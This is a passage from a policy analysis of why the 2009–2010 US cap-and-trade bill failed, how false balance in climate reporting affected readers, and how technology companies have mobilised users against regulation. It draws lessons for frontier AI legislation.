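Meng and Rode first needed to know which companies the bill would have helped and which it would have hurt. Companies' public statements were an unreliable guide, so they used market prices. On the betting site Intrade, people could buy a contract that paid out if cap and trade became law by the end of 2010. If the contract traded at 40% of its payout, bettors thought the chance was about 40%. Meng and Rode compared changes in this price with changes in each company's share price. For example, if a company's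 shares fell by 0.2% relative to the market when the bill's chances rose by ten percentage points, certain passage would have cost the company about 2% of its value. General Electric was among the companies that stood to gain, while Ford, Boeing and Marathon Oil stood to lose, according to *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019).

Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, but the pattern differed between expected winners and losers. They interpreted the difference using a game-theoretic model in which each company lobbies to protect its own value. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, reports the main result that a dollar spent by expected losers lowered the bill's chances more than a dollar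 spent by expected winners raised them. The winners outspent the losers, but the combined lobbying still cut the probability of passage from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Earlier research had valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented worldwide at $467 billion. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives the study's widely reported social cost of about $60 billion.

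The 13-point figure depends on several assumptions, including that Intrade's price reflected what investors believed. But the market was tiny, and in an earlier paper Meng counted only 143 traders, who exchanged contracts worth $190,000 in total. One buyer accounted for 38% of the volume. To check for manipulation, Meng left out the days when the two biggest traders were active, and got a similar estimate of what the bill would have cost companies.

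The evidence that lobbying worked better for the losers than for the winners is weaker. In the 2014 paper, which used a simpler model, Meng found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The 2019 result depends on there being a difference, because if both sides had been equally effective, the winners' higher spending would probably have helped the bill. Meng and Rode couldn't establish why the losers did better, but they suggest that those companies may have been better organised or better informed. Another plausible reason is the filibuster, which made the bill easier to block than to pass.

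Even if the estimate is exactly right, the bill had serious problems besides lobbying, since its chance of passing without any lobbying was only 55%.

### Why the Senate had too few votes

Most of the problem was within the Democratic Party. Democrats and their allies briefly held 60 Senate seats, but Skocpol writes that everyone involved knew some senators from coal and oil states would oppose a price on carbon. Ten Democrats had voted against a milder cap-and-trade bill in 2003. If ten had voted no again, supporters would have needed ten Republicans to reach 60 votes, and in the end they had none.

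The political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020) that polluting industries have allies in both parties, because their owners have influence on the right and their unions on the left, so they have a say in policy whoever wins the election. The 44 Democratic votes against Waxman-Markey fit this general explanation well.

The filibuster allowed this minority to block climate bills. In 2008 an earlier cap-and-trade bill had received 48 votes in favour and 36 against, and its supporters believed at least six absent senators would have joined them, so it may have had a simple majority. Some activists later argued that President Barack Obama should have used the budget procedure that needs only 51 votes. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule this out for climate legislation.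 Many of them preferred not to face a vote on a bill that could pass.

But Republicans had supported such bills before, and John McCain had sponsored two of them. Skocpol measures the party's change with ratings by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on how often they vote its way. The average gap between the parties grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican politicians moved much further than Republican voters. Leah Stokes, another political scientist, blames organised interests for part of this shift. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), a study of state clean-energy laws, she describes how utilities and fossil fuel companies helped turn Republicans against laws that some of them had supported.

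Skocpol gives more weight to the Tea Party, the conservative movement that emerged in 2009 and threatened primary challenges against Republicans who compromised. McCain faced such a challenge in 2010 and dropped the issue. Some of her evidence comes too late to explain the failure. She cites the defeat of Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had backed the bill, but he lost his Senate primary in September, two months after Reid gave up.

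Her best-known criticism is of the bill's supporters. USCAP assumed that if executives and environmentalists agreed on a text, the executives would bring Republican support. The companies could bargain inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to a deal and kept making concessions. Supporters also spent heavily on vague television advertisements about green jobs. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year.

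Skocpol contrasts this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over about two years on a network across dozens of states. When Brown's victory frightened Democrats in Congress, these groups pressed them to pass the health reform, but nobody could do the same for the climate bill.

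The comparison is useful, but it overstates what the health campaigners achieved. The Senate had already passed a health bill with 60 votes on Christmas Eve, before Brown took his seat, so Democrats could finish with a House vote and a budget bill. Democrats had no Senate-passed climate bill to use in this way. Health reform also offered insurance to more than 30 million people, whereas a carbon cap would have raised most voters' energy bills for a benefit they might never notice. A larger climate movement would have helped, but it would have had to persuade senators whose states depended on coal.

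The recession probably doesn't fully explain the climate bill's failure, though environmentalists often blamed it. It surely made warnings about lost jobs more persuasive, but the House passed Waxman-Markey during it, and Congress passed health reform in the same economy.

Opponents' money is harder to assess. Gabbatiss cites a 2018 study by Brulle, which found that fossil fuel, transport and utility companies spent far more on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016 than environmental groups and renewable energy firms did. Those totals don't show which side a company was on, and several utilities expected to gain from Waxman-Markey. Brulle also told Skocpol's readers that environmentalists had probably spent more overall than those casting doubt on climate change, but mostly on developing solutions, while their opponents spent their money on politics and public opinion.

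The most convincing account combines several of these causes. Regional interests split the Democrats, the 60-vote rule meant they needed Republican votes, and Republicans had become unwilling to help. Lobbying and the recession made each of these problems worse.

### Popular but a low priority

Most Americans supported regulating greenhouse gases, but fewer saw global warming as a top priority. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in June 2009, three-quarters wanted the federal government to regulate greenhouse gases, and 52% supported cap and trade. In January of that year, the Pew Research Center had asked which of 20 issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Global warming came last, at 30%, compared with 85% for the economy, and it came last again a year later.

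A senator could therefore vote against the majority's view at little risk. Public support was also vague. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of people said they knew what cap and trade was. Opponents renamed it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the average net cost at about $175 per household in 2020, but supporters had no equally simple figure for what a family would gain.

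Public concern about global warming had begun to fall before the recession. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about it rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. An index that the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins built from many polls shows concern dropping soon afterwards. They found that politicians' statements and votes affected concern most, and that the economy had a modest effect. If so, low public concern was partly a result of the political fight as well as a cause of its outcome.

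Researchers who studied the failure disagree about how to design a more popular bill. Meng and Rode would give free permits to the companies most likely to lobby against it. Meng found that investors expected industries just above the cut-off for free permits to do better than those just below it, which gives the idea some support. But Waxman-Markey already gave most of its permits away, and critics on the left attacked it as a gift to polluters. Skocpol would send the money from selling permits to citizens as a yearly cheque, which voters could set against their higher energy bills.

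### Paying people instead

In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law that paid companies and households to use clean energy and set no cap on emissions. It offered roughly $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits. Because it dealt with taxes and spending, it could go through the budget procedure, and it passed the Senate 51 to 50 with no Republican votes. Supporters hoped that new factories, many of them in Republican districts, would give Republicans a reason to keep the law.

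The hope was only partly justified. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the energy credits. But in July only two House Republicans voted against the budget law, which ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels and set early deadlines for new wind and solar farms to qualify. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage largely survived.

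Beneficiaries evidently protected some of the spending, but party loyalty was stronger. Restrictions can also last where the governing party supports them. California has capped emissions since 2013, and in 2025 its legislature extended the programme to 2045. The programme also raises money for popular projects, so it offers only an imperfect comparison between restrictions and subsidies.

### What carries over to AI

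Like climate policy, frontier AI safety legislation aims to prevent distant harms and would benefit a scattered group of people. The AI industry is also split, as the energy industry was in 2009. The history of the US Climate Action Partnership suggests that legislators should be careful about how much they concede for a developer's endorsement. A company can praise a bill while its trade association works against it, and the company's support may not win any extra votes.

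A price on carbon would have raised every household's bills, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan falls directly on a few developers. AI also has no equivalent of the coal states, whose senators had to choose between their party and their voters' jobs. Opponents of AI rules therefore have to make less direct arguments, for example that the rules will slow useful products or help China.

AI policy has also been less partisan than climate policy, and members of both parties have supported Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act. That may not last. Climate bills also had Republican sponsors until supporting them put Republicans at risk of losing a primary.

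The biggest difference between climate and AI legislation is how quickly the subject changes. Senators could bring back similar cap-and-trade bills in 2003, 2005 and 2008 because power stations and the physics of warming had hardly changed in between, whereas a bill about AI models can be out of date before it gets a hearing. New AI capabilities can also change politicians' minds quickly, as Anthropic's Mythos model briefly did at the White House in 2026. Climate campaigners waited years for a storm or heatwave to do the same, but Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that severe weather had no significant effect on public concern.

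## Balance in climate reporting and its effect on readers

Some researchers partly blamed the press for the slow progress of climate policy. Reporters often quoted a sceptic beside a climate scientist, which could make the cause of global warming look like an open question long after most scientists considered it settled. Researchers have since counted how often newspapers did this and run experiments to test whether it misleads readers.

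### Where the norm comes from

The balance norm developed as journalism became a profession and newspapers tried to distance themselves from the openly partisan press. Balance also saves reporters work. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes an earlier observation that it often replaces checking whether a claim is true, because even a trained science writer rarely has the time or expertise to check. A reporter with a few hours before deadline can telephone someone on each side of a dispute about temperature records, but can't settle it. Presenting two opposing sides also makes a livelier story than reporting a finding nobody disputes.

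Quoting both sides also protects journalists from complaints. PsyPost notes that public broadcasters such as the BBC and Australia's ABC are especially sensitive to accusations of bias. By 2014 the BBC was teaching its staff that they did not have to give airtime to fringe views just to seem impartial.

Interest groups can exploit journalists' habit of quoting both sides by supplying someone to disagree. In 1998 somebody leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups that had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. They proposed recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views and training them to talk to journalists, with a media budget of $600,000. They planned to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

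This strategy is most useful when the evidence is one-sided. Reporters will find both views without help if experts are already divided, but a single recruited dissenter can make a finding look disputed when nearly all experts agree. Quoting both sides informs readers well as long as nobody can find a credible expert to defend a view that nearly all experts reject.

### How often newspapers balanced the science

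Boykoff and Boykoff studied four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Their search for "global warming" found 3,543 news stories, not counting editorials, opinion columns and letters. They sampled about every sixth story, 636 in all.

Of these stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff sorted them into four categories:

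- 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes;
- 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution;
- 6% presented only the human contribution;
- 6% presented both views but emphasised doubts about the human contribution.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced stories became common in 1990. By then politicians were fighting over the issue and a small group of sceptical scientists was appearing regularly in the news. Boykoff and Boykoff concluded that balance had become a bias because it made a lopsided scientific debate look even.

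This is persuasive for the later years, but less so for the early 1990s. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was certain that emissions would warm the planet but acknowledged that the warming observed so far could be largely natural. It did not report a discernible human influence until 1995. A story from 1991 that gave both explanations of past warming may therefore have been accurate.

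Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about how to respond to climate change, and classed 78% as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. They treated this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science suffered from false balance, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with what people ought to do about them.

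Other researchers kept citing these results long after the period they covered, often as proof of a continuing problem. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated the results by analysing 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Maxwell Boykoff, who co-wrote the original study, also co-wrote this one. Of the 2,662 articles that took a discernible position on the causes of climate change, 90% accurately described humans as a significant cause, under 6% were balanced and about 4% played down or denied the human role.

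The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials and chose different newspapers. But adding new newspapers doesn't fully explain the change. The New York Times and the Washington Post, which supplied about 70% of the stories in the original search, scored 91% and 94% for accuracy in the later study.

Accuracy still varied by year and by newspaper. It fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers published climate scientists' emails and sceptics accused the scientists of misconduct. It reached 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. Canada's National Post scored 71% and Britain's Daily Mail 73%, while the Toronto Star scored 97%. The three least accurate papers all leaned right.

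A 2019 study seems to contradict this improvement, but it counted articles from a very wide range of outlets, including blogs. Across all of them, 386 prominent climate contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than 386 climate scientists, according to Desdemona Despair's *Media coverage creates false balance on climate science, study shows* (2019). In mainstream outlets alone, the difference was only about 1%.

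Newspapers can report climate science accurately and still cover the politics unevenly. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study of three American newspapers, which found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. They also note that opponents increasingly attack particular policies instead of denying that humans cause warming. A study that records only what articles say about the cause of warming would miss this change.

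### What paired comments do to readers

In several early experiments, some people read an article that presented only the case against a link between vaccines and autism, while others read one that also included the discredited claim of a link. Those who read the balanced version thought there was more disagreement among experts. But the articles were their only source of information, so their conclusion was understandable.

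Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, set a harder test by telling everyone exactly how many experts held each view. In the first three experiments, American participants recruited online saw the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each of ten unnamed films, presented in a table. Critics had praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Some participants also read an extract from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100.

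People who read the paired extracts distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films. The differences between the groups were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, conventionally considered small to medium. The effect was largest in the third experiment, where participants had to rate each extract and so could not ignore it. There, those who read the extracts gave the good films an average of 84 points, compared with 89 from those who saw only the table, while both groups gave the mediocre films about 54.

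Koehler's last experiment, with 393 people, was closer to a policy debate. Each participant read one economic statement and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on the other two, which were about the minimum wage and the effect of automation on wages. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed.

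The paired comments made people see less agreement among economists on the two statements where agreement was strong, but had little effect on the other two. They also made people less inclined to think that economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy. These effects were modest, accounting for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in answers that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. But even showing the exact figures on the same screen did not fully correct the impression the comments gave.

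Koehler did not test any scientific topics, and chose questions on which few people would have strong opinions. Someone already committed to a side might find it easier to dismiss the lone dissenter. But news stories rarely include a table of expert opinion, and a televised argument is more vivid than two written sentences, so real coverage could have a larger effect.

### Weight-of-evidence reporting

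The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists describe the dispute but also tell readers which view most of the evidence and experts support. Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested this in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, even when it appeared with a mainstream view, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. But estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement of the wider consensus, and some of their beliefs moved closer to it (Imundo 2021).

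This looks more encouraging than Koehler's result, but the two are compatible. Koehler's comparison group also saw the expert figures, so the experiment measured how much the paired comments weakened the figures' effect. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement of consensus could make up for the contrarian's influence. It could, but readers might have recognised the consensus even more clearly if they hadn't read the contrarian.

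How journalists convey the weight of evidence also matters. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German university students, a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some versions had three supporters of the vaccine and three opponents, and others had five supporters and one opponent. Having more supporters made no reliable difference, even when all of them spoke.

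A written warning about false balance worked better. In both experiments that tested it, students who read the warning before the discussion lost less of their intention to get the vaccine. The effect was small, and replying directly to the opponent's claims protected that intention more. The students had no earlier opinions about the imaginary disease, and the researchers questioned them right after the discussion, so the effect may not last long or hold for a familiar controversy.

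Describing the balance of expert opinion in words seems to work better than presenting a row of guests. In an experiment described by The Journalist's Resource, a site that advises reporters, 759 people read versions of an invented story about drug pollution. Those whose version explained how expert opinion was divided became more certain of what scientists believed, and then of their own beliefs. The site also advises giving a percentage where one exists, because "97% of climate scientists" corrects misunderstandings better than "most scientists".

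### Doubts about the effect on policy

False balance may not have been the main fault in the coverage. In *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, the political scientist Eric Merkley (2020) analysed more than 280,000 American news stories on ten subjects where scientists or economists broadly agreed, including vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified food. He found that coverage usually favoured the experts' position and only occasionally quoted a contrarian. But it seldom included expert statements about the points of agreement, and even more rarely mentioned that a consensus existed. Many readers may therefore have been unaware of the consensus even if they had never read a sceptic, and leaving sceptics out of news stories would not have informed them.

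Politicians may also have influenced public opinion more than sceptical scientists did. *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley's separate study of 26,000 stories, found a strong association between the prominence of party politicians in climate coverage and public scepticism about climate science. This fits the earlier finding by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins that politicians' statements and votes affected public concern about climate change more than other factors did. Both results are correlations, though, and most people learn what politicians think from the news.

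The evidence that balanced coverage changed votes in Congress is weaker still. Boykoff and Boykoff argued that such coverage gave the government room to delay, but they did not measure legislators' votes and warned against assuming simple cause and effect. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objects that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite years of balanced stories. Accurate coverage didn't produce a law either. In 2009, 91% of the relevant articles in McAllister and colleagues' sample were accurate, but the Senate dropped its climate bill the following year. Balanced stories in the 1990s could still have had a lasting effect, for example by helping sceptical politicians build a following, but none of these studies demonstrates it.

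Reporting dissent also has value. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused Boykoff and Boykoff of making a case for censorship. The institute was not neutral, since the Boykoffs' paper had named it as an industry lobby group, but the worry is reasonable because the expert consensus is sometimes wrong. Doctors long believed that stress and lifestyle were the main causes of stomach ulcers, until two Australian researchers showed that a bacterium was responsible. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A reporter who had refused to quote them because they were in the minority would have missed the story. Under weight-of-evidence reporting, the reporter would have quoted them and told readers that most doctors disagreed.

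### When balance is false

Balanced coverage creates false balance only if experts measurably agree on the exact question the article covers. Agreement can be hard to define because, as Landrum and Slater point out, "scientific consensus" might refer to a majority of a voting body, the result of a poll or the conclusions of published research. There is no fixed percentage at which agreement becomes consensus, so critics of a news story need to say which experts they mean and how those experts' views were measured.

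Several surveys of climate scientists and reviews of published research have found about 97% agreement that humans are warming the planet. This agreement doesn't settle what governments should do, which also depends on how people weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm it would prevent. Boykoff and Boykoff's finding that 78% of stories about climate action were balanced is therefore poor evidence of bias.

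Expert opinion can be measured on some policy questions. On Koehler's panel, 93% of economists agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, so an article that gave both sides of that question equal weight would have misrepresented them. But their agreement doesn't settle whether Congress should pass such a tax, and an article on that question could fairly give both sides equal space.

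## When companies enlist their users against regulation, 2012 to 2026

Tobacco and energy companies reached the public mostly through advertisements, allied groups and the press. A company with an app on millions of phones can ask its customers directly to oppose a bill and give them a button that calls their representative. Several technology companies have tried this since 2012, with mixed results.

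### Why customers defend some companies

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this advantage platform power. A company has it when many people get goods, services or information through its platform and would resent losing access. It differs from lobbying and from threats to move jobs elsewhere. It often works without a campaign, because politicians expect a backlash if they interfere with something their constituents use every day.

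A company can enlist its customers against regulation only if they both like it and rely on it. Lego's customers like the company but can do without it. Electricity customers rely on their supplier but don't love it, and they want the state to stop it from overcharging them. Culpepper and Thelen argue that users of Amazon or Google feel the company has freed them from high prices or inconvenience, so they tend to take its side against regulators.

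The alliance between a company and its users can break when users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies, and the anger that followed helped strengthen the EU's data protection law. The alliance can also break when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. Danish unions got people to think this way about Uber by arguing that its drivers avoided the taxes that pay for the welfare state. Their comic videos about this got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017.

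Whether enlisting users works also depends on who makes the decision. Most Airbnb guests live outside the cities they visit, so they had little influence over city councils that wanted to restrict short lets. Regulators and courts don't need users' votes. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator ruled against Facebook's plan for a free, limited internet service, although the company had spent $45 million on publicity and urged people to send supportive comments.

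Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate their argument and did not test it systematically. In four of the best-known campaigns, the influence of users is hard to separate from other factors.

### The SOPA blackout

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have cut off foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music. Critics feared that the bills would also block lawful material and force websites to police everything their users posted.

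On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia replaced its English-language pages with a protest notice for a day. About 75,000 websites took part, according to CBS News' *SOPA and PIPA Internet blackout aftermath, staggering numbers*, and 8 million Americans used Wikipedia's notice to look up their representatives. CBS News reported 4.5 million signatures on Google's petition, while Ars Technica (2012) reported 7 million.

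In a tally of members of Congress by the news organisation ProPublica, declared supporters fell from 80 to 65 and opponents rose from 31 to 101 within about a day, with another 41 leaning against the bills. Congressional leaders postponed both bills indefinitely two days after the blackout.

The blackout changed what politicians were willing to say, but the circumstances were favourable. Before it, 429 members had not declared a position, so most of the new opponents did not have to reverse themselves. The White House had criticised the bills a few days earlier, and their sponsors had begun to retreat from the most disputed provision, which concerned blocking web addresses. Wikipedia was also an unusually sympathetic messenger, because it is a non-profit and its volunteer editors had chosen to protest.

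### Uber in New York

Uber used the method more often than any other company. In 2014 it emailed customers across California the phone numbers of every state senator and told them an insurance bill would "kill ridesharing" in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber mobilizes customers to channel its message* (2015).

The following summer New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting fleet growth at companies like Uber to 1% a year while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber had about 20,000 of the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles (Fortune, 2015) and 2 million members there, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015). Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars and sent customers to a petition.

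Banjo reported in *Uber wins its fight against New York City mayor Bill de Blasio* that de Blasio soon dropped the cap and settled for a four-month study. Besides campaigning through its app, Uber paid for television advertisements and sent mailers attacking politicians who supported the cap, and Governor Andrew Cuomo took its side. The company also had a reasonable case. It calculated that the cap would let it add only 201 cars in a year, according to Quartz. The main beneficiaries would have been taxi owners, who had donated heavily to de Blasio's campaign.

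The victory lasted three years, until the city council stopped issuing most new licences for for-hire vehicles in August 2018. By then traffic had slowed further and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves, which made the cap an issue of fairness as well as convenience.

### Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed AB 5, a law that could have made app-based drivers employees with rights to overtime pay and unemployment insurance. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and two other companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept the drivers as contractors and offered them a smaller set of benefits. Six weeks before the November 2020 vote, only 39% of likely voters supported the measure and 25% were undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020). It passed with 58.6% of the vote.

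The companies sent customers emails and in-app notices saying that drivers wanted to remain independent. LAist reported that Uber's drivers at times could not pick up passengers until they tapped "Yes On Prop 22" or "OK". The companies also threatened to leave California or raise prices. Their campaign received $205 million and the opposition $19 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*.

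Money alone doesn't explain the result, since the tobacco companies had also heavily outspent their opponents on Proposition 188 and lost badly. The pollster Mark DiCamillo pointed out that undecided voters usually vote no to keep things as they are, but this time they had to vote yes to do that. Some voters also saw the measure as a gain for workers. In a survey of 23,500 people who had voted by mail, 40% of those who voted yes said they were making sure that drivers earned a livable wage.

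The county results fit the theory of platform power poorly. Support reached 70% in Shasta and Glenn, rural counties far from the companies' main markets, while 60% of voters in San Francisco opposed the measure. If reliance on the apps had decided the result, San Francisco should have been among the measure's strongest supporters. But the city is also much further to the left than Shasta, so its regular Uber customers may still have been more likely than their neighbours to support the measure.

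### TikTok's prompt to call Congress

In March 2024 members of the House introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok had more than 150 million American users, many of whom opened it daily, so it seemed well placed to mobilise them against the bill. It showed them a notice warning of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP code and directed them to call their representative. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* quoted a report that some users could not dismiss the notice without calling or restarting the app, but TikTok disputed this.

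Callers, many of them students, overwhelmed congressional offices, and some offices turned off their phones. The same day, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. An aide told reporters that the campaign was backfiring because members were "livid" (Axios, *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt*, 2024). Six days later, the House passed the bill 352 to 65 (Fortune, 2024).

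The calls probably didn't cause this margin, because the bill already had sponsors in both parties and the White House's support. But they strengthened supporters' argument that a company under Chinese influence could manipulate Americans, since TikTok had just persuaded huge numbers of them to lobby Congress. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, national security concerns had led politicians to treat TikTok's users as citizens who needed protection rather than as customers to please.

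Users' attachment to TikTok seems to have mattered more later. The bill became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, then repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business. By then the app had been offline for less than a day.

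### Do people who use AI want less regulation?

OpenAI could reach more people than Uber or TikTok ever did. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 44% used ChatGPT. The share using any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, though Pew changed the wording of its question. About a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day.

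It is less clear that these people depend on any one company. Someone who loses ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude in a few minutes, whereas a TikTok creator could not take their followers to another app. AI agents may change this. OpenAI's agents, called dots, watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites and make purchases once the user confirms the payment. An interruption would cause serious problems for anyone who has handed over that much of their daily business.

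AI developers also start with less public trust. Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 international survey in which 74% of people trusted technology companies to do what is right. In the Pew survey, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a company will find it harder to speak for people who distrust it.

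The evidence on whether heavier users want less regulation is indirect. Navigator Research found that people who use AI daily or weekly view it far more favourably than others do. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. These results suggest that heavy users want somewhat less regulation than other people, but not that most heavy users are hostile to it.

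Other results cast doubt on even that difference. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, but Gottfried and colleagues found that they were also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. In August 2026, half of Americans and 48% of daily AI users described themselves as worried about AI, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The survey covered whether people had read about AI or discussed it, but not how much they used it.

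These surveys covered regulation in general, and people may answer differently when a particular service is at stake. Nicole Moore, who organised drivers against Proposition 22, told the Los Angeles Times that most Californians would have agreed that drivers deserved a basic minimum wage, but that was not the question on the ballot. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who tells a pollster that AI needs strict rules might object to a bill after reading in the app that it would remove a favourite feature.

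Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC in the 2026 elections, planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy, and some would not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. This is nearly the opposite of what Uber did, and of the open public fights that Culpepper and Thelen expect platform companies to seek. The group was copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, but the choice also suggests that its strategists doubted voters would rally to defend AI companies.

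### Which AI rules users would notice

Smokers were uneasy allies for the tobacco companies. Smoking bans interrupted a daily habit, but cigarettes were also killing smokers, and many wanted to quit. Drivers and households had a simpler reason to object to climate bills, which would have raised their energy costs.

A law that requires developers to publish a safety plan gives AI users much less to complain about. It doesn't remove anything from the app, and the cost per user would be tiny. If complying cost a developer with 100 million paying customers $20 million a year, passing on the whole cost would add 20 cents to each customer's yearly bill. To rouse users against such a law, a company would have to threaten something much bigger, such as leaving the state. That threat would be hard to believe while competitors were willing to stay and take its customers.

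Users would immediately notice some other rules, especially any that took away a product they already had. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator caused a longer interruption in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, criticised the order. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added privacy controls and a check on users' ages.

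Age checks affect adults too, because everyone has to prove their age. After Britain began requiring them for pornography and some other online content in July 2025, more than 400,000 people signed a petition to repeal the law, but the government refused. Such checks appear mainly in child-safety laws. A legislator who added them to a frontier AI safety bill would give its opponents a complaint that ordinary users share.

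Delayed releases should provoke less anger, since people rarely miss a product they have never used. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 but did not offer them in the EU, Britain or Switzerland until December, and gave no reason for the wait. Users would notice a delay more if they could see people elsewhere using the product, or if it held back one company while its rivals went ahead.

AI companies are therefore more likely to enlist their users against a power to halt models than against a duty to disclose. The FRONTIER Act's provision for suspending a model is an obvious target, because during the debate in Congress a developer could tell users that the government wants the power to switch off their assistant. That appeal would be weaker once officials had used the power, because they would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk first, and many users would then be thinking about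 their own safety.

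## The first contests over frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT's users took little part in the first contests over frontier AI rules. Company leaders, investors, researchers and charities dealt directly with legislators, and the first company leader to attract wide attention asked for regulation.

### Washington turns against licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards, have independent experts test models against them, and take away the licence of any company that broke the rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, rather than the underlying technology. Opponents of frontier AI rules made similar arguments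 in Brussels and Sacramento over the next sixteen months.

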